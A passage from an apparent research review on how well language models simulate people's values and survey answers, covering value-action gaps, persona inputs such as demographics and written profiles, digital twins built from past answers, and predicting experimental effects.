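The researchers combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, health and religion, to get 132 settings. For each setting and each of 56 specific values from Schwartz's work, a model wrote two actions, one that fits the value and one that goes against it. In one task, the tested models stated how far they agreed with the value in that setting. In a separate task, they chose one of the two actions. The researchers repeated both tasks with eight wordings and averaged the answers.

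The stated value and the chosen action disagreed in 14.2% of cases for GPT-4o, 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 19.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the other four models in between. Shen and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the F1 score, which makes the gap look much larger:

F1 = 2 × (cases rejected both times) / (2 × (cases rejected both times) + mismatches)

An F1 score of 1 means no mismatches. GPT-4o mini did best with 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst with 0.18, although its stated values and actions matched in 81% of cases. Its score is low because the formula leaves out cases in which a model agrees with a value and acts on it, and models agree with most values. The match rate, however, can be high by chance. If a model agreed with three quarters of the values and chose the fitting action for a random three quarters of them all, its answers would still match 62.5% of the time. Models'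 stated values and actions do differ, but less than the F1 scores suggest.

Some mismatches are also debatable. In one setting about work in India, a model rejected social power as a value but chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but many managers do these things without caring about power.

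Whether the gap between stated values and actions makes models worse simulations depends on how large that gap is in people. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave 47 Americans and ten models the 40-item PVQ and then asked them to choose between actions in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. The correlation between the values in their questionnaire answers and the values in their choices was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for the models. These correlations appear to be calculated from average scores on just ten values, so the difference between them means little. When a dilemma came up a second time, people made the same choice only 69% of the time.

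The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. People's scores were noisier because each person answered only about 107 dilemmas, while most models answered 15,000 questions, but noise alone is unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.79. These models had no personas, so the result shows only that switching models adds almost no variety.

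Huang and colleagues also told four of the models to pick the action that best fits a given value, and the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. When told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, the models were slightly less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9 points on average. Huang and colleagues call this drop resistance to role-play, but it might equally be realistic, because someone who values achievement will not choose the most ambitious option every time.

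Models follow an assigned value well when they choose from listed options and one clearly fits. They are less consistent when they write their own answers. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked models which of Schwartz's ten values they should encourage in a person facing a dilemma, then had them write advice to that person. Another model identified the values in the advice. Four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 for agreement between the chosen values and those in the advice, on a version of the F1 score where random answers get about 0.30. Part of the mismatch was unavoidable, since short advice can hardly express ten values.

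Asking the models to reason first lowered the score for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. When reasoning, GPT-4o often considered power, achievement and stimulation but then left them out of its advice. If personas do the same, a researcher simulating ambitious people may find their ambition in the model's reasoning but not in what they say to each other.

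A model can also act on its assigned values too consistently. In a small test in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-4o played an IT professional with a self-direction score of 0.9 who was deciding how to spend the evening after work. It almost always chose the gym when the hedonism score was 0.5 or lower, and 93% of the time when it was 0.6. The test had no human comparison, but few people with such a profile would go to the gym after nearly every tiring day. A faithful simulation should reproduce the gap between people's values and their actions.

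### Personas with an unusual mix of values

Most of these tests of action used no persona or assigned a single dominant value. *Exploring the value-action gap*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology (Lakerveld, 2026), used fuller profiles. It described twelve personas by ten traits from the cultural map, such as religiosity, trust and national pride. Four personas were moderate, four were at the extremes of the map, and four had an unusual mix of traits, such as being devout and traditional about gender but also very tolerant of minorities. Six open models answered as each persona in 616 dilemmas, first rating a value and then choosing one of six actions.

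The table shows the average distance between the stated value and the chosen action for three of the models. The distance can run from 0 to 2, and lower means more consistent.

| Model | No persona | Moderate | Extreme | Unusual mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.642 | 0.379 | 0.491 | 0.563 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.650 | 0.513 | 0.527 | 0.572 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.564 | 0.438 | 0.546 | 0.647 |

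The moderate personas look most consistent on this measure, partly because two mild answers cannot be far apart. On a second measure, which checks only whether the value and the action point in the same direction, moderates did worse than extreme personas in every model. It is fairer to compare the extreme and mixed personas. The mixed personas were less consistent than the extreme ones on both measures in all six models, although the differences were mostly modest and there were only four personas of each kind.

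Lakerveld measured whether a persona's two answers agree with each other, not whether either suits the persona. A model would get a perfect score if it played the devout but tolerant woman as a stereotypical conservative both when rating values and when choosing actions. This is a realistic worry because Liu and colleagues (2024), whom Lakerveld cites, found that models tended to turn such personas into their group's stereotype. Mixed profiles are also common among real people, many of whom do not follow the value circle.

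## Which facts about a person help a model answer as that person would?

A researcher can describe a person to a model by giving their demographics, their life story, their answers to earlier questions, or a statement of their values. In most comparisons, past answers help the most, stated values somewhat less, and demographics very little unless the questions are political. But the order depends on the model. Many models make poor use of a long list of raw answers unless they have been trained on such lists, and a prose description may work better for them.

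### How much is each description worth?

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these inputs on the same people. It used datasets in which each person had answered many similar questions, such as whether a comment is hateful. One model read some of a person's answers and wrote a value profile, a list of the values or beliefs that might explain them. In separate runs, a second model, Gemma 2 9B, predicted the person's other answers from the profile, from the person's demographics, from the answers the first model had read, or with no information about the person. Each version of the second model was trained on half of the people and tested on the other half.

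To compare the inputs, Sorensen and colleagues measured how much each one reduced the predictor's loss:

loss = −ln(probability the predictor gave to the person's actual answer)

usable information = average loss without the description − average loss with it

Suppose the predictor gives a woman's actual answer a probability of 50% with no information about her and 80% with her profile. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, so the profile holds 0.47 units of usable information about that answer. A misleading description has negative usable information because it raises the loss.

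The table shows the results for the four large datasets, with profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Dataset | Demographics | Written profile | Past answers | Share of past answers' information kept by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political and social opinions of about 10,000 Americans | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hateful comments | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| Toxic chatbot conversations | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
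| Moral judgements | none available | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

Even the best input left most of the uncertainty. On the opinion survey, past answers cut the loss from 0.987 to 0.829, so the typical probability that the predictor assigned to the person's actual answer rose from 37% to 44%. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 62.3%.

Demographics did well on that survey because the list included political ideology and party. Ideology alone added 0.091, while sex, education and income added 0.002 each and region added nothing. Calling oneself a conservative is also more like stating a value than reporting one's age. A profile and demographics together added 0.158, as much as the past answers did.

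Sorensen and colleagues conclude that written profiles keep over 70% of the usable information in a person's past answers. This held on all four datasets only when Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the profiles. When the smaller Gemma 2 27B wrote them, they kept 33% of that information on the hateful comments, and predictions on the chatbot conversations were worse than with no information about the person.

The comparison also gives the profiles an advantage. According to the paper's appendix, the profile writer read all the answers set aside for it, while the predictor that worked from raw answers saw at most 32, or 16 for the chatbot conversations. People in the chatbot dataset rated about 400 conversations each, so the writer would have read about 200 on average. By the same measure, a written profile was as useful as about eight raw answers on the opinion survey and four to eight on the hateful comments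 and chatbot conversations.

We can learn little about people from the 94% for moral judgements, because the "raters" in that dataset are single values, rights or duties. Inferring from a rater's judgements that it represents, say, individual liberty is much easier than summing up a person.

A written profile has the advantage that a researcher can read it, correct it, or write one for an invented person. Changing the profile also changes the predictions in ways that make sense. The predictor gave a 94% probability that someone whose profile puts the collective good first would call refusing a vaccine "immoral", and a 92% probability that someone whose profile stresses individual liberty would call it "moral". Given two profiles and two sets of predictions, Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. Many of the profile entries are not basic values in Schwartz's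 sense, though. For example, "Narrow definition of toxicity" describes how someone rates conversations and would help little in predicting their views on immigration.

### Eight profiles for everyone

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether each person needs their own profile. They randomly selected 100 written profiles and searched them for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's answers when each person was assigned to the closest-fitting one. They then placed each new person in the group whose profile best predicted a sample of that person's answers.

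On the opinion survey, two profiles kept 56% of the information in past answers and eight kept 77%, slightly more than the 74% that individual profiles kept. On the chatbot conversations, eight profiles kept 93%, compared with 71% for individual ones. Eight profiles kept only 46% on hateful comments and 23% on moral judgements.

Eight well-chosen profiles can beat thousands of individual ones because the grouping method checks each profile against the person's answers before assigning it, whereas nobody checks an individual profile after the model has written it. The raw answers predicted better than either kind of profile, so Americans' political opinions differ in ways that neither captured. A simulated population built from the eight would have the main camps but little variety within them.

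The groups predicted answers better than the best single demographic trait did. On the opinion survey, they largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the profile writer had no demographic information. On the chatbot conversations, the groups differed mainly in how easily people took offence, and they cut across age, sex, race, education and country.

### Why demographics add so little

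Two separate problems are involved. Demographics say little about most opinions, and models often waste what they do say.

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned the answers of about 93,000 World Values Survey respondents into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death" and trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict a person's other answers. The model was right 73.5% of the time when trained and tested with these statements, and 67.4% with demographics instead. Always picking the most common answer worldwide was right 65.0% of the time, so demographics added only about two points, even for a model trained to use them.

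The second problem shows up in models without such training. Chen and colleagues found that four models could not beat a demographic lookup table on American attitudes, and that the gap was far larger on the WVS. When the models had to give a single answer, they scored 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points below the table. With one prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 17.0% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the table.

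A model given only a few demographic facts about a person has to fill in the rest, and the result tends to be too average and too well informed. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) simulated older Europeans answering questions about personal finance. Respondents simulated from demographics alone gave answers too close to the population average. They also rarely got a question wrong or said "don't know", though real people often do both. Respondents simulated with the person's answers to related questions as well were more realistic in both respects.

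If the prompt already describes a person's values in detail, demographics are mostly redundant. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), simulated respondents from 12 countries retook the WVS with narratives based on people's values. Removing demographics lowered accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. This was an easy test, because the narratives described the values the survey covered. *ExpertIVS* suggests demographics help more when the narrative doesn't answer a question and the model has to guess. Demographics may also do harm, since Atif and colleagues' agents seemed to keep to their assigned values better in conversation without them.

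### Raw answers or a description?

Jiang and colleagues' tests of untrained models date from 2024, but they show why the form of the information matters. For each of 800 people, the models saw up to 200 of the person's statements and predicted 39 others. The table gives accuracy on two versions of the task. In the simplified version, the choice is mostly between agreeing and disagreeing. The full version keeps finer distinctions, such as the one between "very" and "quite" secure.

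| Method | Simplified options | Full options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| World's most common answer | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar real people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained, 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

On the simplified version, 50 statements (60.6%) helped GPT-4o about as much as demographics did, and 200 helped more. On the full version, 200 statements helped less than demographics. A much smaller model used the statements well after training, so they contained the information, but GPT-4o could not extract it.

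This probably explains why studies disagree about whether to give a model raw answers or a description. Sorensen and colleagues trained their predictor and found that raw answers work better. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) used prompts instead of training and found that descriptions of values beat both demographic descriptions and raw survey answers. Yehudai and colleagues also used untrained models, which did worse on average with a completed questionnaire than with a sentence about one value.

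Du, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *ValueSim*, went further and turned the raw answers into a story. For each of 100 WVS respondents, they took 232 answers, including demographics, and had a model predict the remaining 58 in three steps:

1. The model writes a backstory that includes every answer and addresses the person as "you".
2. It answers each new question three times, considering the person's reasoning, feelings and habits in turn, and explains each answer.
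3. It weighs the three answers and explanations against each other and chooses a final answer.

Du and colleagues compared this with two simpler prompts. One listed all 232 answers, and the other listed only the three answers whose questions were closest in meaning to the new question.

| Model | All 232 answers | Three closest answers | ValueSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.8% | 40.4% | 45.2% |
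| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.5% | 33.7% | 41.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.9% | 25.2% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.7% | 46.5% | 50.4% |

Random guessing would be right 19.4% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would be a better baseline, but Du and colleagues do not report its accuracy. In Jiang and colleagues' data, which come from the same survey but cover a somewhat different set of questions, that baseline was right 48.7% of the time. ValueSim may therefore predict individuals' answers hardly better than a method that ignores who they are.

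The story contributed less than the name suggests. When Du and colleagues kept the three-way questioning but replaced the story with the original answers, accuracy fell by 4.5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7.2 for Qwen, but rose by about a point for Llama and DeepSeek-V3. The story seems to help most when the model has to answer straight away. Without the three-way questioning, the three weaker models scored roughly 8 to 13 points higher with the story than with the list of 232 answers, and DeepSeek-V3 scored about 2 points higher.

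A story can organise facts for a model that would otherwise lose track of them, though extra reasoning can provide much of the same benefit. The story adds no new facts and can introduce mistakes. One backstory, of a 45-year-old Hungarian, says in a single sentence that the person is not a member of a labour union and is actively involved in one. It also reads more like a questionnaire in prose than a life story, with remarks such as "level 7 on a scale of 1-10".

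All four models did better when given more of a person's answers, but the gains shrank after about 100 answers. A questionnaire of that length is still long when the researcher hopes to avoid asking the person more questions.

### Interviews

Interviews produce life stories that people tell in their own words. As *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) recounts, Park and colleagues built simulated respondents from interviews with 1,052 Americans and found that they came close to the retest ceiling, while those built from demographics alone did worse. (How close a digital twin can get is the subject of the next section.)

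Park and colleagues also replaced the interviews with the same people's answers to the General Social Survey and a personality test. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked about as well. Interviews therefore seem to help because they reveal a lot about a person, and a long questionnaire can reveal a similar amount.

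Interviews may still leave out how people decide. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), one model interviewed people and another used the transcripts to predict their personality scores and their answers to 25 dilemmas. The paper concludes that interviews bring out people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. For example, someone may seem generous throughout an hour-long interview without saying whether she would lend money to an unreliable brother.

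### When do extra facts help?

Fröhling and colleagues studied which questions benefit from a fuller persona. They used four surveys from Germany and the United States and six open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. From each survey they took the ten questions on which people disagreed most and the ten on which they agreed most. They built each persona from five facts about a real respondent, then compared the simulated and real distributions of answers.

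With personas, the models matched people better on questions that divided them than on questions where most people agreed, and without personas the pattern reversed. One would expect this if a model's default is close to the majority answer. A persona adds little when nearly everyone gives that answer, and can pull the model away from it, but when people disagree, the model needs some basis for answering differently for different people.

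The choice of facts mattered too. Fröhling and colleagues picked the five facts for each question in several ways, such as taking those that correlated most strongly with people's answers, those worded most like the question, or those the model rated most important. Correlation worked best. The models chose less useful facts, and often chose different ones when prompted again. Even for Llama 3.3 70B, the most consistent model, the most frequent choice was among the five facts in only 58% of runs on average.

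Choosing facts by correlation requires real answers to the question the researcher wants to simulate, so it is useful only if an earlier survey asked that question. The results also concern whole populations, not individuals. Because every persona had five facts, the study does not show how many are enough.

Fröhling and colleagues also review research suggesting that a few relevant facts can help a model as much as many arbitrary ones. In one study, a person's three most relevant past opinions worked as well as demographics, ideology and 16 random opinions combined. In another, irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy on factual tasks by up to 30 points.

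### Two relevant values or all nineteen?

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) apply the same idea to Schwartz's values, but they personalise advice rather than predict choices. They test whether the model's advice reflects what the person cares about, not whether she would take it or give it herself.

They collected answers to the 57-item PVQ from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans. For testing, they selected 152 profiles that differ as much as possible, eight for each of the nineteen values. A model judges how relevant each value is to a question (0, 0.5 or 1), and a simple rule combines this with the person's centred score:

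priority = importance to the person × relevance to the question

The prompt includes the two values with the highest priority. It also includes up to two relevant values that matter less to the person than average, with an instruction to rank them lower.

Suppose a woman asks whether to accept a promotion that would take her far from her sick father. The numbers are invented.

| Value | Importance to her | Relevance | Priority |
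|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Personal security | +0.8 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Caring for close people | +0.6 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Dominance | −1.0 | 1 | −1.0 |

The prompt would mention achievement and caring as strong values and dominance as a weak one. The rule excludes tolerance, her highest value, because it is irrelevant to the decision.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this on dilemmas that set one value against another. They had GPT-4o mini rate how strongly each piece of advice expressed each value, then correlated these ratings with the person's priorities among the relevant values.

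| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| All nineteen values | 0.292 | 0.214 |
| Two relevant values, with weaker ones to rank lower | 0.372 | 0.354 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the short prompt works better because it includes only the values relevant to the dilemma. Most of the nineteen values in a full profile have nothing to do with a given dilemma, and the model has to work out which ones do.

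Their follow-up test complicates this explanation. When they removed the weaker values from the short prompt, Llama's correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295. The two well-chosen values that remained still did about as well as the full profile of nineteen, but much of the short prompt's advantage may come from telling the model which value should give way to which. The full profile also listed the low priorities, but it didn't explicitly tell the model to put one group above the other. Adding that instruction to the full profile would show how much the selection of values contributes.

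The scoring may also favour the short prompt, because the same method selected both the relevant values for the prompt and the values counted in the score. Human readers noticed only a small difference. On a six-point scale, 51 people rated the two chosen values at 4.62 in the personalised advice and 4.44 in the ordinary advice.

The match was worst for people who put self-enhancement values such as power and achievement first. It was best for those who put self-transcendence first, followed by conservation and then openness to change. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models express kindness and caution more easily because their training already favours them. This agrees with Rozen and colleagues' finding that models rate power lower than people do, even when some of the prompts ask for it. Selecting the right values therefore solves only part of the problem, since a model told that someone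 wants power may still write as if she wanted it less.

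## How closely does a simulated respondent match the real person?

A digital twin may predict a person's new answers only slightly better than a simulated respondent with no information about that person, even when the twin's prompt includes hundreds of the person's earlier answers. Twins do better when the new questions resemble the old ones. Models are much better at predicting people's average answers, and can often predict how an experiment will change that average.

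*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports the latest figures for the early digital twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews. On the General Social Survey, those twins reached 83% of the retest ceiling, which is how consistently people repeat their own answers. Twins built from demographics alone reached 74%. The interview-based twins reached 80% on a personality test and 66% on economic games. But the interviews are not public, so other researchers cannot check how much of the survey they already covered.

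### Twin-2K-500

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) introduced a public dataset for building such twins. A representative sample of 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions in four waves, which took each person 2.42 hours on average. More than half the questions (279) came from personality tests. The rest covered cognitive ability, economic preferences, demographics, how people respond to pricing, and well-known experiments on errors of judgement. Participants answered some questions twice, so researchers can calculate a retest ceiling.

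In the first test, the twins were 72% accurate on questions left out of their prompts, or 88% of the ceiling. The test had no simpler personas for comparison, and it used well-known experiments that may have appeared in the model's training data.

Peng, Gui and colleagues therefore ran 19 new studies with a total of 1,784 people from the same sample (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job. Each person's twin was GPT-4.1 (April 2025) with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt, and it answered the same new questions.

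| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.001 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over a prompt with no information about the person. The difference from using demographics alone was small enough that it could be due to chance. The correlation improved more clearly but was still low, at 0.197.

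The correlation was 0.080 even when the model was given no personal information, because some studies showed people different versions of a question and the model's answers changed with the version. Part of the twins' correlation of 0.197 probably comes from this too.

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the Twin-2K-500 data, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0. Much stronger models have appeared since, but because GPT-5 did not beat GPT-4.1, there is little reason to expect that a stronger model will automatically be a better twin.

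### How accuracy can be high when correlation is low

Peng and colleagues calculate accuracy for each outcome from how far the twins' answers are from the people's:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin and person / length of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one point out of a possible six, so it scores 83%. This is a generous measure. Even if people's answers were spread evenly from 1 to 7, answering 4 for everyone would score 71%, because the average miss would be 1.7 points. Answers to most questions are less spread out, so a model that gives the typical answer can score higher, which is why the generic persona did so well.

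Correlation instead measures whether people who score higher than others also have higher-scoring twins, so answering 4 for everyone gets no credit.

Peng and colleagues give an example with two people of similar demographics who rate how little control they feel they have over their lives, one answering 2 and the other 4. Simulated twins based on demographics might both answer 3, which is one point off for each person. Twins based on full histories might answer 3 and 5, which is equally accurate but puts the two people in the right order. Something similar happened in one of the 19 studies, where full histories raised the correlation on a question about lack of control from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

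The correlation between simulated and real answers is enough for a researcher who wants to know which people are more likely to support a policy. Estimating how strongly a particular person supports it also requires accurate individual answers, because simulated respondents can rank people correctly and still get every person's level of support wrong.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and found five:

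- Insufficient individuation: twins stay too close to the model's default answers. On average, they were closer to a persona with no personal information than to the people they stood for.
- Stereotyping: twins rely too much on demographics. Their answers were closer still to those of the demographic personas.
- Representation bias: twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.
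- Ideological bias: twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They also accepted hiring algorithms more readily.
- Hyper-rationality: twins knew too much and reasoned too well. On questions with correct answers, they tended to show perfect knowledge.

The fourth distortion matters most for simulating values. Trust and willingness to pay for other people's care are close to what Schwartz calls benevolence and universalism. The twins leaned in the same direction as models without a persona do on values questionnaires, and giving them hundreds of a person's own answers did not remove this tendency.

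The evidence for stereotyping is weaker. Much of how people answer is unpredictable, so even an ideal predictor with limited information would often be closer to a demographic guess than to the person. Peng and colleagues' comparison also doesn't show that the twins exaggerated the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues measured that exaggeration directly, but in their own simulations. Full histories raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, so the twins did use some information beyond demographics.

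The higher accuracy for moderates may also partly result from how accuracy is measured. A cautious answer near the middle of the scale is never far from a moderate person's answer, but it can be very far from an extreme answer.

### The 3% figure

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, partly because the two teams calculated them differently. Park's team compared each person with their simulated twin across many questions, whereas Peng's team compared people with each other on one question at a time.

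Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show why this matters. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, people rate the importance of friends at 90 on average and their willingness to share a false news story at 10. A model that answers 90 and 10 for everyone will match the pattern of almost any person's answers, without any information about that person. To remove this advantage, Ahn and colleagues subtract the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the twin's:

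person's deviation = person's answer − average human answer

twin's deviation = twin's answer − average human answer

de-meaned R² = (correlation between the two deviations)²

The result is the share of variation between people that the twins' answers account for. The model that always answers 90 and 10 has no deviations, so its share is zero.

The twins from the 19 studies had a de-meaned R² of 3.05%, compared with a retest ceiling of 53.6%. Ahn and colleagues calculated the ceiling from 126 questions that 2,057 people in the Twin-2K-500 sample had answered twice, typically four weeks apart. About half of the variation between people was stable over that time.

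Ahn and colleagues repeated the analysis with other data. The four datasets included more than 400,000 participants, but the 3.05% figure comes from only 1,728 of them.

| Data | People | Questions | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies | 1,728 | 133 | 3.05%, or 4.44% with the best prompt |
| Twin-2K-500 questions | about 2,050 | 49 | 3.87% to 6.21% |
| 210 social science experiments, with a model trained on most of them | 315,512 | 4,364 | 5.78% |
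| Only the experiments left out of that training | 53,753 | 555 | 0.73% |
| American election surveys | 4,256 | 4 | 10.77% |

Ahn and colleagues analysed the same answers as Peng and colleagues, so the 3.05% is not independent evidence against the twins. It looks worse than the correlation of about 0.2 mainly because explained variation is the square of the correlation. Taking square roots turns 3.05% into a correlation of 0.17 and the ceiling of 53.6% into 0.73. The twins therefore reach about a quarter of the ceiling in correlation, but only about a twentieth in explained variation.

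The twins' answers do contain some real information about their people. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the personas among the respondents 10,000 times, the shuffled twins never explained more than 0.028% of the variation. But the twins lost to a very simple rival. Across questions, the average answer of everyone else correlated with a person's own answers at 0.45, compared with 0.34 for the twins. (This rival only works if other people have already answered the question.)

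Ahn and colleagues think the problem lies in what a persona can convey. In their analysis of the twins' errors, only 4.9% of the variation came from some people being harder to predict than others in general. They attribute 44.0% to stable combinations of a particular person with a particular question. They argue that a persona describes the person but doesn't specify how that person's answer to each question will differ from the average.

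This explanation is too strong, because one description can have different implications for different questions. A model given the information that a woman is devout can raise its estimate of how often she prays without changing its estimate of her views on bank fees. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether people's differences from the average on old questions predict their differences on new ones at all. If they don't, better models won't help much. A conventional statistical model trained on the same 500 answers could show how much predictive information they contain.

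Few supporters of simulated respondents have tested them this strictly. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that favoured such simulations and included some evidence. Of these, 33 checked only aggregate results.

### Twins from other surveys

Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results with the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed people in Germany repeatedly for 41 years. They used three open models to build twins of 500 participants and tested them on 183 questions that they had kept out of the prompts. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, 0.590. Like Peng and colleagues, they calculated correlations across people for each question, so the 0.590 can be compared with the earlier 0.197.

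The likely reason is that the German test was easier. The panel asks each person more than 900 questions in a single year, on subjects such as work, family, household equipment and how people use their time. The prompt may therefore still include questions similar to the one left out, and many answers can be inferred from others. Someone who is retired, for example, is unlikely to report a long commute. The 19 American studies, by contrast, often used situations unlike anything in the twin's prompt. The German figures also pool all 183 questions, so they do not show how well the twins did on values or attitudes.

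Accuracy and correlation also changed separately for the German twins, where letting the models reason before they answered improved the correlations but not the accuracy.

Stojanov (2026), in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, covered a wider range of psychology with much less information about each person. The 177 participants completed a questionnaire measuring 91 psychological constructs. GPT-4o then answered as each of them, using either their demographics alone or their demographics and Big Five personality scores.

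Adding the personality scores made the answers much more varied, bringing them closer to the human spread, but improved the match with individuals only modestly. Much of the added variety must therefore not have matched the real differences between people. Averaging several answers from the same persona reduced the errors, as one would expect if some of the variation was random. The overall result suggests that five personality scores are too little to predict most of a person's other characteristics. Because it again combines all 91 constructs, it doesn't show whether values are easier or harder to predict than the rest.

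### Are values easier to predict?

There is some evidence that simulated respondents resemble real people, at least for whole populations. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used the LISS panel, a long-running survey of Dutch households. They built personas from people's answers before 2023 and had three models predict the same people's later answers. In the main test, the models predicted answers to the panel's regular questionnaires on subjects such as religion, health and politics. The personas contained only background facts and answers to one-off surveys, so the models could not simply repeat what a person had said the last time the panel asked.

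The table shows how often the models predicted a person's exact answer, for 500 people.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | not tested | not tested |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 48.6% | 51.5% |
| Plus a summary of past answers | 52.1% | 49.7% | 52.8% |
| Plus the past answers closest in meaning | 53.1% | 51.0% | 53.4% |

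Giving GPT-5.4 everything the researchers knew about a person raised its accuracy in predicting that person's answers by about five percentage points. We have no figure for how often people repeat their own answers, so we can't tell how much higher its accuracy could have gone.

The distributions of answers improved much more. On a measure where 0 means the simulated and human distributions are identical, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.530 with no personal information to 0.306 with the fullest personas. Some of this gain was inevitable, because the answers vary little when one prompt without a persona is run 500 times.

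The simulated distributions were closest to the human ones for family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. They were furthest from them for personality and for social life and leisure. Jia and colleagues suggest that political and religious views change slowly and that people reveal them in many of their other answers, whereas a person's social life depends on experiences that the persona may not include.

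The subject of a question also helped predict, in the same direction, whether the model would get an individual's answer right. But the amount of disagreement about a question and the number of possible answers mattered more. The models did best on questions with little disagreement and for people whose answers were common, so a twin is especially likely to be wrong about someone with an unusual combination of values.

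The simulated people also did not fall into the same groups as the real ones. Jia and colleagues grouped each set of people by their answers, then scored how well the groupings matched, where 1 means identical groups and 0 is the match expected by chance. Most combinations of model and persona scored about 0, and the best scored 0.133.

Other results suggest that the advantage for values is narrower. In Peng and colleagues' studies, correlations were lower for political outcomes and where one answer was clearly more socially acceptable, and higher for outcomes about helping others and about conflict. In the American election surveys that Ahn and colleagues analysed, the models recovered a fair amount about people's party and ideology, which are easy to infer from each other, but almost nothing about how patriotic they were. So a twin may get a person's values right when the prompt contains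 something close to the answer, but it can't be relied on to infer them from other facts about the person.

### Predicting an experiment without predicting the people

Models have done much better at predicting how a message changes people's average answers. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants. In such an experiment, some people read a message, such as an argument for vaccination, others read a different one or none, and everyone then answers the same questions. GPT-4 received the messages and descriptions of hypothetical Americans, and estimated how each person would respond. The predicted effect is the difference between its average estimates with and without a message.

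GPT-4's predictions of experimental effects correlated strongly with the real effects. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model had not simply memorised the results. On a second set of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

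A correlation of 0.85 for effects is compatible with one of 0.2 for individual people, because the two measure different abilities. Suppose that four people support a policy at 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, and that a message raises each of them by 5 points. One model answers 50 for everybody without the message and 60 with it. It cannot tell the four people apart, but it correctly predicts that the message raises support. A second model gives each person's original answer with or without the message, so it ranks the people correctly but predicts no effect.

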